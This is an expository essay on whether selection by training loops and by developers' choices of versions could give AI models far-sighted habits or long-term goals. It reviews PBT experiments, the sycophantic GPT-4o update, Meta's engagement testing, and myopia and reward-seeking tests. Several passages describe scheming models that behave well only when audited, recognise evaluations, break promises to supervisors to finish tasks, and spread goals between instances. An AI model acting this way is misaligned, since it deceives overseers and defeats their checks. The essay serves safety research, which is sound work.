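Doulazmi and colleagues measured the long-run effect on simulated robots. They compared PBT with random search, which trains the same number of learners but never copies them. PBT's interval was one million steps, a conventional choice for these tasks. The table gives the rewards after 50 million and one billion steps, and includes their own method, MF-PBT, which runs sub-populations at several intervals.

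| Task | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

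On Walker2D, PBT was ahead of random search at 50 million steps and then barely improved for the rest of the run. It finished behind random search on four of the five tasks. On the humanoid task, learners can get stuck in solutions such as running on one leg, because leaving them always makes the score much worse at first.

Tuning is only part of the problem. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all hyperparameters and used PBT only to copy networks, it still sometimes did worse than training the learners independently. They attribute this to a loss of diversity, since repeated copying fills the population with descendants of a few networks that led early. The simulated news site used this copy-only form of PBT. Loss of diversity would also weaken selection for far-sighted habits, because an outer loop can select only on differences between learners.

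Newer versions of PBT do not reliably solve this. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five versions on image classification and reinforcement learning. Some replace the random changes to hyperparameters with Bayesian optimisation, which models earlier results to predict which settings will do well. These tended to be greedier than the others, which helped when quick gains also led to good final results and hurt when they did not. No version was best in both situations. The paper also showed that the theoretical guarantee for the Bayesian versions covers only the greedy schedule of hyperparameters, which takes the largest improvement available at each outer-loop step. Previous work had claimed that these versions approach the best possible schedule.

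The interval is a large part of the explanation. Chebykin's (2026) dissertation, *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*, which includes the comparison, describes the interval as a mechanistic cause of greediness. Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT at four intervals and found that the best one depended on the task. The best interval was 50 million steps for the humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, both far longer than the conventional one million.

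### How a greedy outer loop can still favour later reward

An outer loop that is greedy in this sense does not account for the rest of training, but it can still account for many steps in the environment.

In their Atari experiments, Xu and colleagues used the greedy form of their method, which considers only the immediate effect of γ on the learner's parameters. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that work in this area usually makes just one inner update before each outer update, although using several can give better results. Although Xu and colleagues looked only one update ahead, they evaluated that update with a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.995, which gives substantial weight to rewards 100 or more game steps away.

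For an outer loop that adds up rewards, we can work out how long a delay it tolerates. Suppose a learner takes an action at every step of an interval of T steps. Each action loses c immediately and brings b after a delay of d steps, in an environment that does not reset. All T losses fall within the interval, but only T − d of the gains do. The action therefore raises the learner's total when b(T − d) is greater than cT, which means

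d < T(1 − c/b)

In the self-prisoner's dilemma, b is twice c and d is 1, so the interval T must be greater than 2. With the same payoffs and an interval of one million steps, the outer loop would favour actions that take up to half a million steps to bring a benefit. An interval can be more than long enough to reward a change in the environment even when it is far too short for choosing a learning rate.

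An outer loop that scores only the end of each interval tolerates even longer delays between an action and its benefits. By then the learner is collecting the gains from its earlier actions, and the losses from those actions no longer count. The delay can even exceed the interval if the learner survives several rounds in the same environment. Something like this would have to happen on the news site, because an average user type visits only once in ten steps, and that visit raises its odds of returning by at most 3%. A recommender gains little from this within a single interval, but the effect builds up if the recommender or its copies remain in place.

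A long interval therefore lets the outer loop reward slower effects, but it also gives the inner loop more time to train away habits that reduce immediate reward. On the news site, when a reader is equally likely to click either of two articles, a habit of choosing the one that will bring the reader back could survive.

Attempts to reduce greediness shift this balance further. The slowest sub-population in MF-PBT has an interval of 50 million steps. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) starts with a short interval and doubles it whenever progress stalls and training restarts. On average, this method matched or beat five earlier versions of PBT across eight tasks. If the environment persists, each doubling doubles the longest delay that a summing outer loop would tolerate.

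Dalibard and Jaderberg's version favours some learners for how fast their scores improve, on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. That is reasonable when the task stays the same. On the news site, however, a recommender's score can also climb quickly because its hardest users are leaving, and a measure based on the rate of improvement would rate that recommender as promising.

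The published tests of these methods can't show whether this happens, because they use image datasets and simulated control tasks in which one episode does not change the next. Running MF-PBT on the simulated news site would test this directly. If its slower sub-populations narrowed the audience more than the faster ones did, at the same accuracy and after the same number of steps, then the method used to reduce greediness would also be strengthening selection for later reward.

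## Observed practice: how developers choose among checkpoints and versions

A company can select among its models without an automated outer loop. Its engineers train several versions, compare them, release one and build the next version on it. If the comparison includes results that arrive too late to affect the training reward, the engineers may favour, intentionally or not, habits that the inner loop does not reward.

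AI safety researchers who raise the possibility that developers' choices among checkpoints and versions could make a model act for the long run also doubt that the effect is large. Population-based training (PBT) can compare dozens of learners many times within one run, while engineers compare a few models every few months. The engineers' choices may provide too little selection to make a model act this way.

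### How much selection a choice supplies

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one of N candidates gives at most log₂ N bits, and deciding whether to release a single update gives at most one bit.

This limit matters most for rare traits. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a long-term plan and always beats candidates without one. The winner among ten candidates will have such a plan only about 1% of the time, because usually none of the ten does. A choice among N candidates can make a trait at most N times as common. Hinton and Nowlan's 20-bit string would turn up in about 0.1% of searches through 1,000 candidates.

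A habit that every candidate already has to some degree is much easier to strengthen. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Let s be a candidate's score and t the strength of its habit, both in standard deviations from the mean, with a correlation of ρ. Then

t = ρ·s + √(1 − ρ²)·e

where e is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest s leaves the average of e at zero, so the habit moves ρ times as far as the score does.

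| Candidates | Most bits supplied | Expected best score | Shift in a habit with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | +2.51 | +1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | +3.24 | +1.62 |

In an invented example, a company has ten versions of a chatbot that sometimes end an answer with a question to keep the user talking. The versions do this in 20% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. How often a version does it has a correlation of 0.5 with the share of test users who come back the next day. If the company picks the version with the best return rate, the habit rises by 0.77 standard deviations, or about 3 percentage points.

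The small effect of each round accumulates. If the engineers train ten new candidates from the winner, and these vary as much as the first ten did, the habit's frequency rises by another 3 points. The habit appears in about 35% of answers after five rounds and about 51% after ten. Spreading 50 candidates over five rounds has more than three times the effect of choosing once among 50, which would raise the frequency by only 4.5 points.

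The inner loop can limit this growth. The habit levels off at about 26% if each round of training removes half of its excess over 20%, and at about 51% if each round removes only a tenth. Noise in the comparison also slows the growth. When chance accounts for half the variance in the measured return rates, the correlation falls to about 0.35 and each round adds about 2 points.

The shortage of bits is therefore a good reason to doubt that engineers would stumble on a rare, fully formed plan, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could strengthen a common habit over several releases, if the version with the habit gets its later benefits before the comparison ends. Whether that happens depends on what companies measure.

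### Votes on a single conversation

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

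A choice among 27 variants provides at most 4.8 bits of information, and the best variant should score about two standard deviations above the average, partly through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs many of them and has its own models on the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other developers' models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

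They also simulated the gain from private testing, but their two figures are hard to reconcile. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. The first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among variants, and the second about 27. Two random draws differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the 38-point gap between the two larger models fits the smaller standard deviation better, though one pair is weak evidence.

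The Arena's voting process does not measure long-run effects. Each vote covers one conversation, and the visitor's next prompt goes to another pair of models, so a model that made people easier to please would help its rivals as much as itself. The Arena therefore selects for immediate appeal. This selection may not even affect the models that people use, because the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the company offers to the public.

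Testing more private variants can also strengthen the inner loop by letting a company train more directly on what the site's visitors like. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, they collected 19.4% of the site's prompts, up from 5.9%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

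### Return visits and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. OpenAI first ran automated evaluations and safety checks, and had its own experts talk to the model. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. The test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update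 because the users who had tried it liked it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B testing, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

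A return visit the next day is a cross-episode effect because it happens after the conversation that prompted it. OpenAI tracked these visits, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important internal measure. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

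So at least one real outer loop has measured something a myopic inner loop would ignore. Neither account gives the length of the A/B test or how much return visits counted in the decision. If the handful was five versions, choosing one supplied at most 2.3 bits of information. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a similar choice each time would total at most 12 bits.

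But the sycophancy seems to have come mainly from the inner loop. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so even a perfectly myopic learner would pick it up. The A/B test failed to reveal the habit and probably favoured it, but this isn't evidence that selection favoured a habit that sacrifices immediate reward. A version that lost the side-by-side comparisons but won on return visits would be better evidence, and neither account describes one.

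OpenAI's rollback also illustrates how an unwanted trait can survive because it comes with useful ones. The company went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a sensible response to flattery that soon annoys people, but it would also extend the horizon of any process that uses the measure. If developers reward or select a model for how satisfied users are months later, they favor any behavior that makes users easier to satisfy, including behavior that changes the users themselves. The recommender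 on the invented news site had the same incentive.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement in January 2026, it wrote that this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Attachments that users had formed over months of conversation thus affected how long OpenAI kept GPT-4o available and what its successors were like. But those users may have judged GPT-4o the better product, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of their preference came from habit.

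### A week of engagement at Meta

Meta has published a more detailed account of selection on longer-term results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the language models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built these models between January 2024 and September 2025 and released the last eight generations to the public. Its stated goal was engagement, and it measured breadth and depth of engagement using statistics on how groups of users behaved.

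Each generation went through the same cycle.

1. Meta collected conversations with the current model, and annotators compared alternative responses for how engaging they were.
2. It trained reward models on these comparisons, then used them to train a new chat model.
3. It evaluated several checkpoints offline and chose one to deploy.
4. It ran an A/B test on the public for seven days.

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react, but found only two reliable enough to use, and only for picking training examples. One predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes. The user behaviour that fed into training therefore covered ten minutes at most, while the A/B test covered a week. Training would not favour a chatbot habit that brought people back four days later unless it also pleased the annotators or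 kept the current chat going.

This gap between the two loops makes Meta's process the closest of these cases to Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Seven of the eight public models beat the baseline on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues describe each cycle as a small step and expect the steps to add up, as they do in the chatbot example above.

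The week-long tests did little of the selecting, however. A test that seven out of eight models pass provides about half a bit of information on average, or roughly 4 bits over the eight releases. Most selection happened offline, where reward models and human raters judged individual responses. The online results probably had more effect by leading engineers to change the questions they asked annotators. Meta also trained each new model on conversations with the previously deployed one, so any lasting change in how people chatted would carry over into the new training data.

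It's also unclear why engagement rose. Over the same generations, the share of instructions the characters followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and image generation contributed significantly to engagement. People may have come back because the characters had improved. Developers could check by switching users of a new version back to the old one after the test. If those users still chatted more than people who had used the old version all along, the new version would have changed its users, and that change would count in its favor in a longer A/B test.

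### The behavioral selection model

Companies select on safety and character as well as engagement. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to think about training and developers' choices together. Its unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences the model's behavior. For example, a coding model might contain a pattern that hard-codes the expected test answers. Mallen and Shlegeris combine two considerations to predict which patterns a finished model will have.

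Two factors affect which patterns arise in a model. The first is how far the actions a pattern produces cause that pattern to keep or gain influence over the model's behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris trace this with a causal graph that runs from actions, through their effects, to influence in deployment. The second is the prior, which covers everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely to arise, such as its simplicity or its frequency in the text the model first learned from.

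In the basic version of the graph, a model can gain influence only through training reward. Three kinds of motivation then do equally well. A model may want reward or influence itself (fitness-seeking), want some distant outcome and treat deployment as a means to it (scheming), or have a collection of narrower drives that together produce the same behaviour. If the models are all competent, developers can't use their training scores to tell which motivation each one has.

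Developers' choices add a second route. They test a trained model, decide whether to deploy it and change the training if they dislike what they find. A pattern may then face conflicting pressures, since the behaviour that earns the most reward in training may fail the developers' tests. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues only reward accepts, even though the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, while a model that acts to keep its influence declines.

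Declining gives up reward now in return for surviving the developers' next decision. Cooperation in the self-prisoner's dilemma involves the same exchange, but without foresight. A model that understands how developers will judge it could make the exchange deliberately, without many rounds of selection to build the habit.

Ideally, inspections favour the motivations developers intended. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that inspections can also favour models that behave well in order to be deployed, if developers can't identify such models. If developers retrain a model until it passes, it may also learn to recognise evaluations and behave well only during them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

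Myopic training with overseer ratings, as in MONA, weakens the link between outcomes and selection. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer would be just as fit under this supervision as under ordinary training, because it would do whatever the overseer rates highly.

This framework for reasoning gives no probabilities. Much depends on the prior, especially when developers make few choices, since choosing among ten candidates can make scheming at most ten times as common. Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that the order of events in training may matter in ways their graph can't capture. For example, a model that gets caught cheating early may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have succeeded.

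### Selecting with a misalignment test or training on it

Alignment researchers disagree about whether developers should train models to pass a misalignment test or save it for the final choice of model. One argument for saving it starts from an example in which 10% of a company's training ideas produce an aligned model. The company has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass.

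If the company penalises failure during training, gradient descent will probably find those small changes. The finished model passes, but its chance of being aligned stays at about 10%.

Now suppose the company leaves the test out of training and discards any finished model that fails. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned. Since 18% of all models pass, the company should expect to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

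The first result is a judgment about how gradient descent is likely to behave. The second follows from the assumptions, which critics have focused on.

One assumption is that each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. A company's ideas come from the same people and use similar methods, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the company keeps trying until a model passes, it will get a pass in either case, and that model will be aligned only 10% of the time. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 10%, and on the third it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works.

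The starting figures may also be too generous. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned to about 2%. Real developers also look at which earlier models scored well and try something similar, rather than drawing ideas at random. This makes their search a little more like training on the test.

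A different reply is that training on a test can make a passing model more likely to be aligned, even though it makes the test less informative. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times as likely aligned models are to pass as misaligned ones. In the original example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass, so the odds for a passing model are even. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models to 40% but leaves them only twice as likely to pass. The odds are then 4 to 6 before the test and 8 to 6 for a passing model, which is a 57% chance of alignment, compared with 50% from selection alone. This could happen if the training happens early, before the model is capable enough to fake a good result and while its values are still easy to change.

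Both sides can be right about different tests. The original argument holds up best when a company has several unrelated ideas, rejects few models and doesn't redesign its training around the test results. It holds up less well when a company improves the same model over many generations.

### Reusing the same tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated many generations of selection with an imperfect alignment test. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, not a neural network. Each belief has two numbers, its true value to the world and the signal it gives on the test. A deceptive belief has a negative value and a positive signal. A model's score F is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and its chance of being copied into the next generation is proportional to exp(βF), where β sets the strength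 of selection.

The correlation between signal and value mattered most. When it was zero, a quarter of beliefs were expected to be deceptive at the start, and selection raised the share to about 35%. When it was perfect, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs in this simple version, because the models only copied existing beliefs and soon ran out of differences to select on. Once random changes introduced new beliefs, stronger selection raised test scores much further, from about 0.70 to 0.96 at the highest setting, while true value stayed slightly negative.

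In Eicher's version with three clusters of beliefs, a deceptive cluster that made up 10% of the pool led to a final population in which 32% of beliefs were deceptive. But the 32% counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, and the neutral cluster, centred close to zero on both, contained some of these from the beginning. Selection therefore caused less of an increase than these figures suggest.

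Eicher also tried several remedies. Evaluators who got better at recognising true value reduced deception, but test scores fell. Updating the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Only a combination of better evaluators, changing questions and random variation reduced deception and raised true value without lowering test scores. Since random variation alone raised scores considerably, it may have just offset the loss from better evaluators. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, which would help separate their effects. None of the simulated beliefs has delayed effects, so the results concern imperfect tests, not long horizons.

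Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes the same problem as a practical limit on a plan for aligning early human-level systems. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many different methods. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the training and try again. Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale. When partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, it adjusted the training, which partly fixed the cheating.

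Each pass through this loop puts some selection pressure on the audits. If a model passes only after many attempts, developers may have selected one that evades the audits. Anthropic estimates that a handful of attempts could be too many if developers have only two or three auditing methods and are unlucky, while a full set of excellent methods might withstand thousands.

A rough calculation shows how the number of methods could make such a difference. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model and each method misses 10% of them, independently of the others. With two methods, one model in 100 gets past both, so ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing one that does. With six methods, only one in a million gets past them all, and even 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance. But if all six miss the same models, such as those that can tell they are being audited, they are no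 better than a single method, and ten attempts have a 65% chance of letting a misaligned model through.

The calculation also assumes that the developers' changes don't depend on the audit results. In practice developers would use those results to decide what to change, and a change that removed only the visible symptom would leave the model misaligned and harder to catch. Anthropic therefore wants developers to fix the underlying cause, and recommends adding new audit methods late in the process if many attempts are needed. Earlier rounds can't have selected for models that evade a method nobody had yet used, unless it misses the same problems as the old ones.

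## Language models: does selection produce long-term goals or only habits that pay off later?

A chatbot can end its answers with questions that bring people back the next day, even if it has no representation of the next day. An outer loop that favours this chatbot strengthens that habit. Safety researchers worry more about a model that has a long-term goal and plans how to achieve it.

People have used an imaginary stamp collector to argue about the difference between long-term goals and habits that pay off later. The collector is a program that is rewarded at the end of each day of training for that day's stamps. A hundred collectors train in parallel. The inner loop updates their weights every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best.

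Suppose the collector can also write to dealers, and take some invented numbers. Writing a letter uses the time it needs to find one stamp, and brings in two stamps 20 days later. The inner loop trains letter-writing away, because writing lowers that day's count. But a collector that writes one letter a day gives up 50 stamps in its first 50-day round and receives 60. If the outer loop ranks collectors by their totals, it favours the one that writes letters.

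### A habit, a policy that tracks results, or a goal

Three quite different programs could write that daily letter:

- A collector with a fixed habit writes one letter a day, whatever happens.
- A collector whose policy tracks results writes for as long as replies keep arriving.
- A collector with a goal about the future predicts how many stamps each option will bring over the coming weeks and picks the best.

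While the dealers keep replying, all three behave identically, so the outer loop can't distinguish between them. A tester could distinguish them by freezing the weights and removing the delayed payoff. If the dealers announce that they won't answer letters posted from today, the planner stops writing today. The tracking collector stops after 20 days, when the replies to its old letters run out, and the collector with the habit never stops. The tester could also move the payoff. If the dealers start sending stamps to anyone who phones, only the planner phones before phoning has earned it a stamp.

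A collector might ignore the announcement because it doesn't understand it, so the tester should check that the collector reacts to similar news about today's stamps. The change must also be of a kind that never appeared in training, since a collector that has seen many such announcements may just have learned to stop when it sees one. Planning alone doesn't show a long-term goal, because a collector could plan only until midnight and so never write a letter.

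### What the 2020 learners could represent

The learner in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma can have only a fixed habit, because its policy is a single number, the probability of cooperating. If cooperation stopped increasing later rewards and the learner got no further training, it would go on cooperating at the same rate. If PBT were still running, the population would move towards defection, but only because the outer loop would copy different learners.

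The recommender on the simulated news site has only a little more information to work with. It sees just the current user's type, so whatever its network computes, its behaviour can be written as a table with ten rows, one for each type. It gets no information about who visited yesterday or whether the audience is shrinking.

These experiments could not have produced a planner, however strongly selection favoured planning. We therefore can't use them to judge whether selection would produce a planner in a language model, which can read a description of its situation and predict what will happen next.

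### Would planners win?

In the dispute over the stamp collector, one side says that the outer loop would produce a program that repeats the kinds of behaviour that brought in stamps before, including some that took weeks to bring in any, rather than one that tries to maximise stamps. The other side replies that a planner would collect more stamps than such a program because it can foresee when a behaviour is about to stop working. The program that repeats past behaviour would carry on until it collects fewer stamps or the outer loop replaces it.

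Selection rewards only what has already worked, and planning may be one of the things that worked. The outer loop copies whole networks, so if a network collected many stamps because it planned, its copies will plan too.

Whether planners collect more stamps depends on how often the world changes and how much time planning takes. Suppose planning each day takes as long as collecting a tenth of a stamp, and the dealers sometimes stop replying on the first day of a round. The table shows how many fewer stamps each collector gets than one that chooses perfectly without spending any time on planning.

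| Collector | Quiet round | Round in which the dealers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 0 | 50 |
| Policy that tracks replies | 0 | 20 |
| Planner | 5 | 5 |

On average, the planner beats the tracking collector only if more than a quarter of rounds bring such a change. Even that may not be enough, because the outer loop selects after every round. Suppose ten of the 100 collectors are planners, and the rest track replies but are otherwise identical. The planners will rank last in the first quiet round, and the outer loop will overwrite them all. If every round brought a similar change, the planners would take over the whole population in four rounds, or 200 days.

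A planner also needs accurate predictions. Sceptics pointed out that even in Go, where the rules are simple and fixed, a strong program can badly misjudge some positions. The other side answered that programs that don't search ahead tend to be even easier to fool, and that AlphaZero and MuZero, which do search, play better than any that don't. This is good evidence that planning can win when the program can simulate the consequences of its moves, but weaker evidence for settings where the program has to guess how people will react.

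Finally, the outer loop needs planners to copy, and chance alone would rarely produce one. But the inner loop may produce them. Even myopic training can teach a collector to plan within the day, because working out which shops to visit before they close raises the day's count. The outer loop would then only have to extend this planning to later days.

This last route seems the most relevant to language models, which already plan within long tasks and have learned a lot about how people behave. It is still unclear whether selection makes them plan further ahead or only adds habits that pay off later.

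### The prisoner's dilemma as a test for language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposed the self-prisoner's dilemma as a test for language models. In it, Krueger expects that pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict text, should not teach a model to influence its environment. The test is meant to catch exceptions, ideally before a model is capable enough to recognise that it is being tested.

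A model that cooperates may just be imitating far-sighted people. Removing or moving the payoff would not rule this out, because a good imitation would also respond to the change. One commenter suggested checking whether the model cooperates across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. If it cooperated only when the prompt suggested a prudent character, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

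A further problem with fine-tuning the model with γ = 0, as Krueger prefers, is that REINFORCE is slow to change a learner that almost always cooperates. At a learning rate of 0.1, the one-number policy takes about 270 steps to fall from 90% cooperation to 50%, but about 2,160 if it starts at 99%. A language model that starts out strongly cooperative could still be cooperating when a short test ends. To guard against this, testers could also start some runs from a version that mostly defects, and continue until both kinds of run reach the same cooperation rate or clearly settle at different ones.

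### The steering test

In 2022, Murphy and Megan tried a different test on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT models derived from them. They call a language model non-myopic if it makes a worse prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) to do better over several tokens.

Their prompts told the model to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B. One was abusive and false, and the other was a polite greeting. They measured only how likely the model was to write each letter. The letters are harmless, so a preference for the polite answer's letter might mean the model was looking ahead to the text that would follow.

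Across 1,088 prompts, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference between polite and abusive answers. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably towards the polite answer. When both answers were polite or both were abusive, the preference almost disappeared. The prompts reused about 32 pairs of answers in about 25 templates, so the results are less certain than the number of prompts suggests.

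Murphy and Megan later realised that a myopic model could behave in the same way if it had learned to avoid a letter that appears next to abusive text in the prompt. They designed a follow-up that compares prompts where a single letter is a natural reply with prompts that lead the model to repeat the whole answer. If the model avoids the abusive option more strongly when it would have to write that option out, they would count that as non-myopia.

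Even this result would be hard to interpret, because looking ahead often helps a model predict the next word. To choose between "a" and "an" before an animal's name, a model has to anticipate the name. In an informal check, GPT-3 preferred "a" when the description fitted a tiger. This shows that it looked ahead, but not that it would sacrifice accuracy on the current word to do better on later ones.

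A critic added that a model would also avoid the abusive option if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive, and saw no reason to call the same behaviour myopic in one model and non-myopic in another. Murphy and Megan answered that the training matters, and that non-myopia is the more likely explanation when training has graded whole answers. The critic seems right that the behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model is myopic.

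Both tests stay within a single answer, which is usually one episode. A closer match to the outer-loop problem would be a model that words one answer so that a reviewer scores a later, unrelated answer more generously. Murphy and Megan list a test across episodes as an idea for future work, and would have been very surprised to see such behaviour in GPT-3.

### Results from 2026

More recent experiments also lack an outer loop, but they use better methods to find out what a model's behaviour depends on. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, trained models to identify a hidden target. The model could pay to use tools that gave clues, and had to decide when to stop and answer. Sometimes two clues would change the best answer together but not separately. A planner may buy the first clue in order to use the second, but the first clue has no value under a rule that counts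 only the next step's benefit.

Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with several known decision rules in situations where the rules disagree. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, behaved most like the optimal planner when training rewarded only the final result, and most like a one-step rule when training rewarded immediate progress at each step, with γ = 0. Both results held when the tasks used unfamiliar wording. In versions of the task without natural language, raising γ moved the models' behaviour from the one-step rule towards the planner, and the switch occurred between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7.

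This is direct evidence that myopic training can produce short-sighted behaviour in a language model. It would also be a good baseline for an outer-loop experiment. Researchers could link the tasks, so that a choice in one affects the next, and test whether PBT moves the γ = 0 models towards planning across tasks. However, the comparison only identifies which of the listed rules the behaviour most resembles, so it can't reveal the model's internal procedure.

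Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to moving the payoff in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) will reward. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Stating opposite preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that the developers like it too.

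The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often two checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run broke it. This run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
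| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour changed with its beliefs before the new behaviour had earned any reward, which a fixed habit can't explain. The grader's influence on harmless choices of coding style also grew during training, although the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests.

But the benefit in these experiments is the grader's approval of the current work. The results don't show whether the model cares about later episodes, or whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both motives. A variant could test whether the model cares about later episodes by using documents in which a low score now leads to easier tasks in the next episode. A model that cares only about the current score should ignore that information.

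### Fitness-seeking AIs

Reward-seeking is one of several motives that the behavioral selection model calls fitness-seeking. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three main kinds. A model may want high reward for the current episode, a high return (the discounted sum of the rewards that follow) for its current action alone, or influence in deployment. A model that wants influence may give up reward if that makes developers more likely to choose it.

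The essay argues that training may favour these motives over long-term schemes. A schemer has to reason that scoring well now will serve its distant goal. If that reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may fade, leaving a model that just wants to score well. But if developers keep discarding models that fail honest tests, the models that remain may care more about what happens later. Both points rest on argument rather than measurement.

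Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that motives may also change after training ends. It describes the process roughly as follows.

1. A company deploys many instances of a model with short-term motives.
2. One instance starts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. This might happen by chance, because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, or because it reflects on what seeking reward means when nobody is assigning any.
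3. The instance passes the goal on through shared context, such as memory files, chat channels or a common codebase.
4. Instances that adopt the goal have a reason to spread it further, while those that want only a good score today have little reason to spread anything.

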